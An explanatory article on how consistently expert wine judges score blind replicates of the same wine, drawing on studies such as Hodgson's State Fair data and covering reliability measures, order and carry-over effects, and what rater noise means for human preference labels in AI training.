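# When expert tasters disagree with themselves, and what this means for human ratings in AI

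## What does it mean for a judge to disagree with themselves?

Expert tasters score wine, food and drink for competitions, guides and producers. When an organiser serves a taster the same item twice without saying so, the two scores often differ. Self-consistency, also called intra-judge or intra-rater agreement, is how closely one judge's repeated scores for the same item match. It is separate from agreement between judges, which is how closely different people's scores match. Two judges with opposite tastes can each repeat their own scores exactly. Self-consistency also matters in artificial intelligence (AI), because developers rely on people to compare and grade what their systems produce, and those people can contradict themselves too.

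*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed four years of scores from panels of four expert judges. Each panel tasted a flight of 30 wines that included triplicates, three glasses poured from the same bottle. These glasses were blind replicates, meaning identical samples that a judge scores more than once without knowing it. Suppose a judge, J1, gave the three glasses of one wine 80, 90 and 96 points. J1 would not be a rare exception. In Hodgson's data, only about one judge in ten kept a wine's replicates within a single medal group, and another tenth occasionally scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold.

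### The parts of a score

A simple model treats any score as a sum of four parts:

score = quality + severity + taste + occasion noise

Quality is the average score the item would get from many judges over many tastings. Severity is the judge's habit of scoring everything higher or lower than other judges do. Taste is the judge's lasting like or dislike of this particular item, beyond what its quality and the judge's severity would predict. For example, a judge who is strict in general may especially like oaky whites. Occasion noise is the part of the score that changes from one tasting of the item to the next. J1 was scoring the same wine in all three glasses, so quality, severity and taste stayed the same, and the whole spread from 80 to 96 is occasion noise.

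The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, made a similar split familiar in a 2021 book on unwanted variability in human judgment. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the scoring of grant applications. Level noise comes from differences in severity, with some judges harsher overall than others. Pattern noise comes from the pairing of a judge with a case, as when one reviewer is hard on quantitative proposals and another on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is the variation the same reviewer would show if they scored the same application on a different day. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which is about cancer doctors, gives the book's equation as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², where pattern noise includes both taste and occasion noise. The terms are squared because, when the parts vary independently,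 their variances (squared standard deviations) add up but their standard deviations do not.

Whether taste counts as "noise" depends on what the score is for. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony said that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's performance, and counted the rater's idiosyncratic response to the person as part of the noise. That seems right for a pay review, but it would be odd to call someone's taste noise when they are choosing a painting for their living room.

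Quality in this model is also only an average of opinions. If every judge overrates sweet wines, the error becomes part of the quality term, and repeating the tastings won't reveal it. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is whether it is correct. A judge who gives a wine the same score every time is reliable, but that score may still be wrong.

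### Why the item has to come round twice

Severity is easy to estimate without replicates, by comparing a judge's average score over many wines with other judges' averages for the same wines. Taste and occasion noise are harder to estimate without replicates. Suppose J1 was of middling severity and had tasted only the glass that earned 96, and that the other judges had averaged 86. The ten extra points might be a lasting fondness for the wine or a temporary boost that would have vanished ten minutes later, and a single score can't separate the two. More judges do not help, because each has their own taste and occasion noise.

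A second tasting helps separate taste from occasion noise, because taste stays the same while occasion noise varies independently between tastings. Subtracting one score from the other cancels quality, severity and taste, leaving only the difference in occasion noise. The variance of that difference is twice the variance of the occasion noise in a single score.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used a repeat to measure all four parts. They asked 95 women, none of them art experts, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, and to do it again a week later. About half the women followed their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

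| Source of variation | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item (quality) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater (severity) | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Rater × item (taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Residual (occasion noise) | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Small session effects make up the rest. With a single session, the last two rows could not have been separated, and 69% of the variation in the artwork ratings would have been counted simply as disagreement. The repeat session showed that two-thirds of that 69% was steady preference. The residual may be somewhat too small, because people who remember last week's rating can give it again. This is less likely with blind replicates in wine tasting, because anonymous glasses are harder to recognise. *Disentangling Wine Judges’ Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference* (2017) used blind replicates to fit a similar division of wine scores, and concluded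 that awards depend on one draw from a range of scores the judge might have given.

Many studies of noise don't ask judges to rate the same item twice. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) measured level and pattern noise among people who labelled test questions for AI systems. Each person labelled a question at most once, so the audit could not separate occasion noise from the rest of the residual.

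J1's three glasses came within one flight, so their scores cannot show whether a mood raised or lowered every score that day. Some of the variation may also have come from the wine itself. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) points out that aeration, temperature, a tired palate and carryover from the previous wine can all make the scores of blind replicates differ. "Occasion noise" refers to whatever changed between tastings, without identifying the cause.

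### Measuring J1

To see how the measures work, suppose that J1 met four triplicates in the flight, wines A to D, and gave them these made-up scores:

| Wine | Scores | Mean | Range | Sum of squared deviations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84, 84, 80 | 82.7 | 4 | 10.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 80, 90, 96 | 88.7 | 16 | 130.7 | 8.1 |
| C | 80, 80, 80 | 80.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| D | 88, 90, 96 | 91.3 | 8 | 34.7 | 4.2 |

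**Range** is the highest score minus the lowest. It is easy to understand, and a competitor who wants to know the worst case will look at the 16. But it uses only the two extreme scores, and it tends to grow with the number of glasses. If errors follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 1.1 standard deviations for two glasses and 1.7 for three, so ranges from two and three glasses are not comparable.

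**Pooled standard deviation** uses every score. The fifth column shows, for each wine, the sum of the squared distances between its scores and their mean. These four sums total 176. Each wine has three scores, but estimating its mean uses up one degree of freedom, leaving two per wine and eight in all. Dividing 176 by 8 gives 22, whose square root is about 4.7 points. This is the typical size of J1's occasion noise. Under the bell-curve assumption, about two-thirds of J1's scores for a wine would fall within 4.7 points of J1's own long-run average for it. With only twelve scores, though, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 9 points.

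Pooling also assumes that the judge is equally noisy on every wine. J1's standard deviations run from 0 to 8.1, and although three glasses per wine are too few to prove anything about one judge, Bodington reviews research in which the variance differs between wines and between judges. The three 80s for wine C may be weak evidence of a precise palate, because a judge who gives every disappointing wine the lowest mark in normal use will repeat that mark easily. A more serious problem is that a judge who gave every wine 85 would have a pooled standard deviation of zero, even though those scores wouldn't help anyone tell the wines apart.

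**Test-retest correlation** deals with that. It compares the scores from two rounds and runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the two sets rise and fall in perfect proportion. For our uniform judge it is undefined, because the scores don't vary. But a judge who added ten points to every wine in the second round would still get a 1. *Test–Retest Reliability of Virtual Reality Devices*, a study of headsets for eye testing, makes the same point about instruments, that high correlation is not enough to establish agreement. It therefore used a Bland–Altman plot, which shows the difference between each pair of measurements against their mean and makes a uniform shift easy to see. In the table, the correlation between J1's second and third scores is 0.94, although three of the four wines moved by 4 or 6 points. Between the first and third scores it is 0.30. Both figures come from only four wines,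 which is far too few for this measure.

**Intraclass correlation** (ICC) is the usual way to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + error variance)

J1's error variance is 22. The variance of the four wine means is 27.4, but each mean averages three noisy scores, so this figure still includes a third of the error variance, or 7.3. Subtracting that leaves 20.1 for the wines themselves. The ICC is 20.1 / (20.1 + 22), or about 0.48, which means that a little under half of the variation in J1's scores came from differences between the wines and the rest from occasion noise. With only four wines, a 95% interval runs from just below 0 to about 0.95, so the estimate illustrates the method but is too imprecise to show much about J1's consistency.

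The meaning of an ICC depends on whether the scores come from one judge or several. A judge's taste counts as a real difference between items when the ICC is calculated within that judge, because it repeats, but as error when the ICC is calculated across judges. The two numbers can be far apart for the same data. In the study by Leder and colleagues, the women's ratings of artworks correlated 0.71 with their own ratings a week later, but only about 0.2 with one another's. Some versions of the ICC also ignore a uniform shift in scores, while others count it as error, so "ICC = 0.7" is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used and whether it was calculated within or across judges.

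**Kappa** is for categories, such as medals or pass and fail, where subtraction makes no sense. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, gives the general form:

K = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the proportion of repeated verdicts that match and P(E) is the proportion that would match by chance. As an illustration, take the thresholds of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, which gives bronze from 80 points, silver from 85 and gold from 90. J1's twelve scores would earn seven bronzes, one silver and four golds. Each triplicate contains three pairs of glasses, and 8 of the 12 pairs match, so P(A) is 0.67. Two medals drawn at random from J1's twelve, with replacement, would match 46% of the time, so P(E) is 0.46. Kappa is therefore (0.67 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), about 0.38.

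Converting scores to medals hides some differences and exaggerates others. The drop from 84 to 80 on wine A disappears, while the two points between 88 and 90 on wine D become a change of medal. Plain kappa also treats a change from gold to silver as no better than a change from gold to bronze, which weighted versions correct by counting larger changes more heavily. The size of the change matters in practice. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* reports that document examiners who unknowingly judged the same handwriting again repeated their exact conclusion 68% of the time, but came within one category of it 92% of the time. Most of the inconsistency was in how strongly they stated a conclusion.

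All of these measures need repeats, which take time and money, and Amidei notes that the extra work can make people careless. Preferences can be partly checked without repeats, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has contradicted themselves. This check is weak when ties are not allowed, because random choices among three items avoid a cycle 75% of the time. It also assumes that the person keeps to one criterion. Someone who compares two sentences for grammar and the next two for fluency may produce a cycle without any lapse of attention.

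### The same judge looks worse when the items are alike

Reliability is the ratio of true-score variance to total variance, so it can fall even when the judge's error stays the same. If J1's error variance stayed at 22 and the wines' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, as in a flight that ran from faulty bottles to great ones, reliability would be 100 / (100 + 22), or 0.82. Among closely matched wines with a standard deviation of 2 points, it would be 4 / (4 + 22), or 0.15, because wines that similar would not stay in order when J1's scores have an error of 4.7 points.

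Statisticians call this range restriction, and Hesselberg and colleagues found an example among four Norwegian research funders. Reviewers for the Foundation Dam differed least. On a seven-point scale, their scores were on average 0.54 points from the mean score of the application, compared with 0.66 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. Yet the reliability of a single review was lower at Dam (0.18) than at the Cancer Society (0.29), because Dam's scores were bunched more tightly. These figures measure agreement between reviewers, but the same arithmetic applies to one judge.

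A low reliability coefficient can therefore mean either that the judge is inconsistent or that the items are nearly equal. The pooled standard deviation shows which, so it helps to report both. The choice of items can also bias the result. Leder and colleagues ran preliminary tests to pick artworks and faces that people liked to very different degrees, because a uniform set could have exaggerated the role of private taste.

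### How human ratings enter AI

Raters, the people who assess AI outputs, face the same kind of task as J1. Harvey and colleagues distinguish two forms of this task, judging an item against a rubric and saying which of two AI-generated responses is better.

The second form produces a preference label. A rater sees a request and two responses to it and picks one. Developers collect many such labels and use them to train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that people tend to prefer. The common method assumes that the probability of a rater choosing response A over response B is

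P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's number and e is the base of natural logarithms. Equal rewards give even odds, and a gap of 2 gives A about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Developers then train the language model itself to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

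Asking raters to compare two responses instead of scoring them removes one of the four parts, severity, because a harsh rater is harsh on both. Taste and occasion noise remain. Suppose J1 chose between two wines by scoring each in private and picking the higher, and the wines' true scores for J1 were 5 points apart. Each score has an error of 4.7 points, so the difference between them has an error of about 6.6 points, and J1 would pick the wrong wine nearly a quarter of the time. Real raters see the two responses side by side and may do better, but an error that looks modest on a 100-point scale can still reverse many choices when the options are close.

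Expert grading is more like the wine competition. A doctor, lawyer or programmer reads an AI system's answer and scores it, often against a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain. All four parts affect the grade. Severity matters most when different experts grade different systems, since one system may then score higher only because its grader was more lenient.

Human ratings are also the standard for checking LLM judges, language models that score outputs in place of people. For this reason, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) tries to separate meaningful signal from noise in those ratings. The standard can be one user's single vote on a pair of responses, as it was in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026). If that user happened to prefer the response most readers would think worse, every competent LLM judge was marked as disagreeing.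 A second vote from the same user on the same pair would show whether the preference was stable, but Harvey and colleagues find that annotation teams rarely collect one.

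## How much do wine judges' scores change when they taste the same wine again?

Robert Hodgson studied the California State Fair wine competition, which dates from 1854 and has collected repeat scores from its judges for years. According to Storr, in *Wine tasting*, its 70 or so judges include critics, sommeliers, academics and winemakers, and they taste about 2,500 wines a year. Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography with a small winery, had once tried judging and wanted to quit because the other judges seemed so much better at it. The chief judge later agreed to let him slip repeat glasses of the same wine into the tastings.

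### The State Fair experiment

Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel's flight of 30 glasses included four wines served three times each. All three glasses of a wine came in the same flight, so the wine had little time to change. Judges at the fair score the wines on their own before discussing them. Hodgson counted only those first scores, so a colleague's arguments cannot explain the differences.

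Each judge's scores for three glasses of the same wine had a pooled standard deviation of 3.6 points, on a scale from 80 to 100. If errors follow a bell curve, two glasses of the same wine would differ by about 4 points on average, and the best and worst of three by about 6. One medal group covered roughly 4 points, so a typical difference between two glasses could move a wine to the next medal. The 10% of judges who stayed within one medal group scored the three glasses of each wine within 4 points of each other, while the 10% who ranged from bronze to gold gave at least one wine scores that were 12 or more points apart. Judges gave all three glasses the same score 18% of the time.

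The steadiest tenth of judges were probably not just lucky. If every judge had the same noise of 3.6 points on every wine, only about 1 to 3% of judges would have kept four triplicates within 4 points, depending on how they rounded their scores. So some judges were steadier than others, or some wines were easier to score consistently.

Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance for each panel, which splits the variation in scores into parts due to the wines, the judges and the pairing of particular judges with particular wines. In 30 of the 65 panels, the wine was the only significant factor. This result reflects agreement between judges more than self-consistency. In the earlier model's terms, those 30 panels showed no detectable differences between judges in severity or taste. But the test could miss sizeable differences. With noise of 3.6 points and 12 scores per judge, the four judges'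 average scores would need a standard deviation of about 1.8 points before their differences in severity became significant.

The scoring form may have made the judges look more consistent than they were. Bodington notes that by 2019 the fair's form listed each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar next to the space for the rating. If the earlier forms did the same, a judge might have noticed that three glasses had identical details and given them similar scores.

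### Why judges repeat themselves best on wines they dislike

Hodgson found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. The scale may be part of the reason. Every wine that earned no award went into the data as 80, the lowest score, however bad the judge thought it was.

Suppose a judge's private opinion of a wine averages 5 points below the cut-off for a medal, with the usual noise of 3.6 points. Each glass then has a 92% chance of missing a medal, and all three miss it about 77% of the time. When that happens, the recorded scores are three identical 80s, even though the judge's opinion varied as much as it did for any other wine.

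At a tasting in Stellenbosch, South Africa, where judges could score wines from 50 to 100, one judge gave three glasses of the same Pinotage, a red wine, scores of 70, 75 and 80. Bodington (2024) uses these scores in *Context and cross-section data improve analyses of wine ratings* to show how little we can learn from a single rating.

The floor probably accounts for many of the perfect repeats at the State Fair. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and scores came in steps of two, all three glasses would get the same score about 3% of the time, compared with the observed 18%. The floor also means that 3.6 points is probably too low for wines in contention for a medal. If all the perfect repeats were rejected wines, the standard deviation for the remaining triplicates would be about 4.0 points.

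There may also be a real effect, since a musty smell from a tainted cork may well be easier to recognise twice than the difference between a good wine and a very good one. The Australian Wine Research Institute's *Advanced Wine Assessment Course* (2022), a set of notes for aspiring wine show judges, puts fault recognition in the first tasting session and says that judges must be able to identify the common faults quickly. The State Fair scores cannot show how much of the consistency comes from this, because a judge who rejected the same wine twice could not give it two different scores, such as 72 and 78.

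### Were the consistent judges consistent the following year?

Hodgson had hoped to use the most consistent judges as mentors for the others, but judges' consistency in one year did not predict their consistency in the next. Among the 26 judges with results for both 2005 and 2006, the correlation between their consistency in the two years was −0.01.

Twenty-six judges are too few to establish from this result that no judge is reliably better than another. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.40 to 0.38, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

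The measure is also noisy, because a standard deviation estimated from four triplicates has a sampling error of about 25%. If the judges' true noise levels varied by 20% around the average and never changed from year to year, the expected correlation between two years' estimates would still be only about 0.4, barely outside the interval. The wines also changed between years, and a judge whose panel received four poor wines would have looked consistent because of the floor. The finding is a good reason not to pick the best judges from one year's results, but it is much weaker evidence that all judges are equally consistent.

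### How the press reported it

Newspapers and websites often got the details of Hodgson's paper wrong. Asia Sentinel's *Judging the Judges* (2009) reported that only 10% of judges could consistently give the same wine the same rating twice. In the paper, those 10% kept their scores within a single medal group, which is a looser standard than giving the same score.

The judges used a scale from 80 to 100, but the NZ Herald, reprinting an article from the Observer, gave it as 50 to 100 and placed most of the wines in the 70s, 80s and low 90s. This mistake made the judges look more consistent than they were, because 4 points is 20% of the real scale but only 8% of the reported one. The article's example of a typical judge instead understated their consistency. In the example, a wine scored 90, then 86, then 94, which is a range of 8 points, while a standard deviation of 3.6 implies a range of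 about 6.

Storr's article has the right scale, and its "four points from one tasting to the next" matches Hodgson's figure well. But it starts by saying that each judge received 100 wines three times, when each panel received only four wines three times. It also goes too far in concluding that 90% of the judges had no real consistency. Someone who picked scores at random across the whole scale would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, well above Hodgson's 3.6.

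Both articles also describe a later study in which Hodgson followed about 4,000 wines through as many as 13 competitions. Nearly every wine that won gold at one competition received no award at another. Different people judged at different competitions, so the results reflect differences in the judges' severity and taste as well as occasion noise. The study is informative about what a medal is worth, but it does not measure judges' self-consistency.

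### Fifteen years of Australian tasters

Tasters looked more consistent in a larger set of repeat scores. In *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, Gawel and Godden (2008) analysed the scores of 571 people who had taken the Australian institute's course over 15 years. Three-quarters were winemakers, and the others were traders, researchers and journalists. They scored wines for overall quality on a 20-point scale, with duplicates hidden in large flights. They knew the course was assessing their performance, but not which wines it was using to do so.

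Gawel and Godden measured consistency in three ways: whether a taster's first and second scores rose and fell together, how far apart the two scores were, and how often both were in the same quality category.

The first and second scores had a statistically significant correlation for two-thirds of the tasters with red wines and for half with whites. Most tasters were consistent when judged by the gap between their scores. Category agreement ranged from moderate to very high, and was better for reds. Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters may have used the colour of red wines as a cue to quality. They also found that most tasters spread their scores widely, so their consistency did not come from giving every wine a similar score. The tasters' performance did not change systematically over the 15 years.

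A fairly steady taster can fail a significance test because too few wines were tasted twice. With eight duplicates, the correlation between a taster's first and second scores has to be above 0.71 to reach the usual 5% level, while with 20 it only has to be above 0.44. If half the tasters in a study have significant correlations, the other half are not necessarily inconsistent.

The design of the course also tends to help its tasters score consistently. The institute chooses wines that cover a wide range of quality, which raises reliability. In the current version of the course, the class discusses each wine after scoring it, with everyone's scores shown on a screen. A taster who later recognised the wine could draw on that discussion. The institute tells participants not to look for repeats, because in its experience trying to spot them does not work.

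### Are repeat scores closer than chance?

Bodington (2017), in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates*, examined four tastings in which judges unknowingly rated the same wine more than once, including data from the State Fair. Few judges were perfectly consistent, but their ratings of the same wine were closer together than random ratings would tend to be. About a third of judges were within one rank of perfect consistency, and two-thirds were within two ranks. The results varied with the judges' abilities, how the tasting was run and how much the repeated wine differed from the others.

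How often random ratings agree depends on the number of glasses. On a ten-step scale with every step equally likely, two random ratings fall within two steps of each other 44% of the time, and three do so 16% of the time. Real judges use some ratings much more than others, which makes chance matches more common than this. Bodington's result shows that judges are not simply guessing, but a judge can do much better than chance and still give the same wine a silver at one tasting and a bronze at the next.

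In *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine*, Cicchetti (2017) asked whether repeat tastings of one wine can show which tasters to trust on other wines. Randomly selected members of the American Association of Wine Economists tasted a flight of Sauvignon Blanc and a flight of Pinotage. Each flight contained one wine poured three times and five wines poured once. Cicchetti expected tasters who scored the repeated wine reliably to score the other five reliably too. Reliability on those five presumably meant agreement with the other tasters, because each wine was tasted only once. The results largely supported the prediction for Sauvignon Blanc but barely did for Pinotage. Cicchetti suggested that this may be because Sauvignon Blanc has a simpler structure, or because tasters' palates tired on the more complex Pinotage.

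The design matches the Stellenbosch tasting, where 15 judges scored two flights of eight glasses. If these were the same data, the Pinotage result is weak evidence. A standard deviation from a single triplicate has a sampling error of nearly half its true value, so the test would often rank erratic tasters as more consistent than steady ones. Bodington gives the standard deviation of the Stellenbosch triplicates as 4.7 points. That is higher than at the State Fair, but the Stellenbosch scale was more than twice as long and allowed scores below 80.

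### Finding random judges without repeats

In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) analyzed the ratings that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines at a commercial competition, the 2019 State Fair. The study used no repeat tastings, and instead calculated how well the other judges' ratings predicted each judge's own. The correlation was strong and positive for most judges, but the ratings of about 10% were indistinguishable from random ones.

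This 10% may not be the same kind of people as the tenth of Hodgson's judges whose scores ranged from bronze to gold. A judge whose scores look random when compared with colleagues' could be erratic, or could have unusual tastes and repeat every score exactly. Correlations between judges can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

They do reveal something about self-consistency, however. Noise in either judge's scores weakens the correlation between them, so the correlation can't exceed the geometric mean of the two judges' reliabilities:

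correlation between judges ≤ √(reliability of judge 1 × reliability of judge 2)

In the 2019 data, most correlations between pairs of judges were between 0.3 and 0.7. If their errors are independent, a pair at 0.7 must have reliabilities with a geometric mean of at least 0.7. For a pair at 0.3, the formula gives a lower bound of only 0.3, so the judges might be noisy or might just like different wines. The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because two judges who drink from the same faulty bottle, or read the same alcohol content on the form, may be wrong in the same direction.

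### Studies since 2021

Recent research on replicates has mostly reused data from old tastings. Bodington's 2024 article draws on 1,599 triplicates from the State Fair and 30 from Stellenbosch. In 557 of the State Fair triplicates, the judge gave at least one of the glasses a gold medal. The scores in those 557 triplicates had a standard deviation of 3.1 ranks, whereas perfectly consistent judges would have given every glass a gold. This is not a fair estimate of ordinary noise, because selecting triplicates that contain a gold also selects glasses that the judge happened to overrate. It is more relevant to a winery with one gold medal, which has been selected in the same way.

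Berg, Mascha and Capehart (2022), in *Judging reliability at wine and water competitions*, studied agreement between different judges at a bottled water competition and found that they agreed, at best, about as much as judges at some wine competitions. *Enhancing Wine Sensory Evaluation* (2026) describes a script that checks tasters at the laboratory of Portugal's Vinho Verde wine region, measuring how far their scores are from the panel's median and how repeatable they are across tests. Routine checks like these could eventually provide many more repeat scores than a single competition can.

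### Why the studies seem to disagree

Hodgson's results suggest that consistent judges are rare, while Gawel and Godden found that most tasters were consistent. Much of this disagreement comes from their different tests of consistency. The 10% of judges who passed Hodgson's test had to stay within one medal group on every triplicate. In Gawel and Godden's study, a taster could make much larger errors and still get a significant result, as long as they generally scored the good wines above the poor ones both times.

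The table shows how an imaginary judge whose scores have 3.6 points of noise, typical for the State Fair, would do on both kinds of test. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and, for the correlations, that the judge tastes ten wines twice each.

| Test | Result for the same judge |
|---|---|
| Chance of keeping four triplicates within 4 points | 1 to 3% |
| Expected correlation between two tastings, wines differing widely (standard deviation 5 points) | 0.66 |
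| Chance that this correlation is statistically significant | about 55% |
| Expected correlation, wines closely matched (standard deviation 2 points) | 0.24 |
| Chance that this correlation is statistically significant | about 9% |

This judge would almost certainly fail Hodgson's test but would have a better than even chance of passing the Australian one when the wines differed widely. A class of such judges would produce a result close to the half to two-thirds that Gawel and Godden reported. This shows that the main results are compatible, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally noisy.

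The Australian course now repeats wines across days as well as within flights, so overnight changes in a taster's mood or health can add to the differences in scores. Hodgson's judges tasted all three glasses in one flight. If the earlier Australian courses also repeated wines across days, their tasters looked more consistent despite a harder test. This may be because the wines varied widely and the tasters knew someone was assessing them.

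Another possibility is that the Australians were better tasters. The wine website Wineanorak argued in response to Storr that some people are very good and consistent at blind tasting, but that many competitions lack judges of that calibre. Gawel and Godden's results fit the claim that some people taste consistently. A lack of skilled judges is a less convincing explanation for the State Fair results, because many of the judges there were established professionals, while the Australian course was preparing people to become judges. To settle the question, both groups would have to taste the same wines under the same conditions.

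Gawel and Godden's tasters were more consistent on reds than on whites. Cicchetti tested whether consistency on one wine predicts reliability on others, and found that the prediction held up better for a white. Gawel and Godden's study is much better evidence on whether people repeat their scores more closely for reds or whites, because it covered 571 tasters and many varieties, while Cicchetti used one triplicate of each colour.

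## Why does the same expert score the same item differently?

When State Fair judges scored two glasses from the same bottle about 4 points apart, something other than the wine had probably changed. The previous wine may have left a drying sensation in the judge's mouth, or made the next one seem better by comparison. The judge may also have grown more generous or more tired as the flight went on.

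Some of these effects follow a pattern and some do not, so it helps to divide occasion noise in two:

occasion noise = systematic shift + random remainder

A systematic shift recurs under the same conditions. If judges always score the first wine 3 points too low, an organiser can add the points back, or serve the wines in a different order to each judge so that no wine is first for everybody. The random variation that remains has no known pattern, so the organiser can reduce it only by averaging repeated scores. Averaging four independent tastings would cut this noise from 3.6 points to 1.8, but would not remove the 3-point shift if the wine came first every time.

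"Random" here only means unexplained. A judge's score may seem to jump for no reason until someone checks which wine came just before.

### Tastes that linger

Sensory adaptation occurs when a sensation weakens with continued exposure, as when people stop noticing the smell of a room. Carry-over occurs when the lingering effects of one sample change how a judge perceives the next. In red wine, the best-studied example is astringency, the drying feeling that tannins cause, which builds up instead of fading. It takes about 15 seconds to develop and can last about 5 minutes, according to *Sensorial Perception of Astringency*, so a judge who moves on after two minutes may still feel the astringency of the last red when tasting the next.

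Serving the same wine repeatedly isolates this build-up. Ross, Hinken and Weller Swanson (2007), in *Efficacy of palate cleansers for reduction of astringency carryover during repeated ingestions of red wine*, had 18 panellists take six sips of red wine, with a palate cleanser before each set of three, and rate the astringency continuously. With successive sips, the astringency peaked higher and took longer to reach its peak. Unsalted crackers reduced it most and water least, which suggests that residue in the mouth was at least partly responsible.

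Carry-over can also make different samples harder to tell apart. In a study summarised in UC Davis' *Chemical and sensory evaluation of astringency*, panellists who waited two minutes between wines could tell a low-tannin wine from a high-tannin one, but not a medium from a high. The researchers warned that with too little time between samples, people may confuse less astringent wines with more astringent ones.

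However, a lingering flavour does not always affect the next rating. Fryer, Collins and Tomasino (2021), in *Evaluation of Different Interstimulus Rinse Protocols on Smoke Attribute Perception in Wildfire-Affected Wines*, served wines with low, moderate and high levels of the compounds that grapes absorb from wildfire smoke. With two minutes between samples, the preceding wine made no significant difference to a wine's smokiness ratings. A wine's position in the set affected its ratings only for the smokiest wine, and only when panellists rinsed with water.

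All three experiments measured how strong a sensation was, but competition judges score quality. Extra astringency might lower a delicate wine's score by several points without affecting a robust wine's score.

### Comparison with the wine before

A good sample can also lower the score of the next one even when no trace of it remains in the mouth. Psychologists call this hedonic contrast. To isolate it, researchers give two groups the same test samples and vary only what each group tastes beforehand.

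In *Hedonic Contrast and Condensation*, Zellner, Allen and colleagues (2006) had people rate fruit juices diluted until they were neither pleasant nor unpleasant. People who had just drunk good full-strength juices rated the diluted ones lower than people who had not. In a second experiment, people who had just drunk the full-strength juices also expressed weaker preferences between pairs of diluted ones. Zellner and colleagues call this condensation. If it also happens in wine tasting, an excellent wine would make the ordinary wines after it seem worse and more alike. A judge would then be less likely to rank those wines in the same order again, even if the judge's error stayed the same.

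Expertise does not prevent contrast. Rota and Zellner, in *The categorization effect in hedonic contrast*, found that both orchid experts and novices rated plainer orchids lower after attractive ones. But experts sort things into finer categories than novices do, which can reduce contrast between items of different kinds. Zellner, Kern and Parker (2002), in *Protection for the Good*, surveyed people about how much they liked gourmet and ordinary coffees. They found substantially less contrast among people who thought of the two as separate categories, and a similar result for specialty and regular beers. Finer categories are little help to a wine judge when a flight contains one grape from one region, because all the wines belong to the same category.

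### First or last?

In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) gave 142 people in Ontario between two and five glasses of wine and asked for their favourite. The tasters expected different wines, but each person's glasses all held the same one, so only their position differed. With two glasses, about 70% chose the first. With four or five, people still often chose the first, but they also often chose the last, especially if they had scored high on a test of wine knowledge.

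Mantonakis and colleagues explain both results with one rule. The taster compares each new glass with the favourite so far, and the favourite wins 70% of the time. In a series of five, the first glass wins all four of its comparisons 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. The last glass only has to win one, so it ends up the favourite 30% of the time. The second glass does worst, at 0.3 × 0.7³ = 10%, because it has to beat the first and then win three more comparisons. Less knowledgeable tasters may make fewer of these comparisons, which would leave the first glass ahead.

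Most of these people were not professional tasters, and they picked a favourite at the end instead of scoring each glass. Studies closer to real judging disagree about which position is best:

- **Baking.** On the television show The Great British Bake Off, judges taste one round of dishes blind. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial position bias among experts*, found that they favoured the first dish, as did judges on other English-language versions of the show. The last dish had no advantage.
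- **Whisky.** Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues (2018), in *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky*, analysed 136 tastings of seven whiskies each at a shop in New Zealand. The last whisky got the highest ratings, even after they adjusted for its age and alcohol content. The order was not random, though, and the host may have saved the best bottle for last.
- **Beer.** Wolfe and Wolfe, in *Questioning Order in the Court of Beer Judging*, randomised the order of 207 beers at a homebrew competition with 13 judges. The correlation between a beer's score and its position was −0.11, which they took to mean that order hardly mattered.
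- **Wine.** Bodington (2012), in *804 Tastes*, found no position bias in nine double-blind tastings by experienced tasters.

The beer result is compatible with a larger effect than it seems to be. Scores had a standard deviation of about 5 on a 50-point scale. If they varied that much within flights, a correlation of −0.11 would mean a fall of about 1.7 points from the first beer to the last in a flight of ten. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.24 to 0.03, so the true fall could be more than twice as large, or there could be none. The correlation also differed between judges. It was −0.54 for the most affected judge, although the most extreme of 13 judges will usually look more biased than they really are.

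### The same Beaujolais twice

A competition in Lyon for the year's new Beaujolais provides a more direct test. Each year about a hundred wine professionals taste there in juries of four to six and score the wines out of 100. In 2012 and 2013, researchers served every jury the same wine twice, first and next to last in a series, without telling anyone. The table shows how the average scores of the 19 juries changed.

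| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score when served first | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Average score when served next to last | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Average change | +3.2 | +2.1 |
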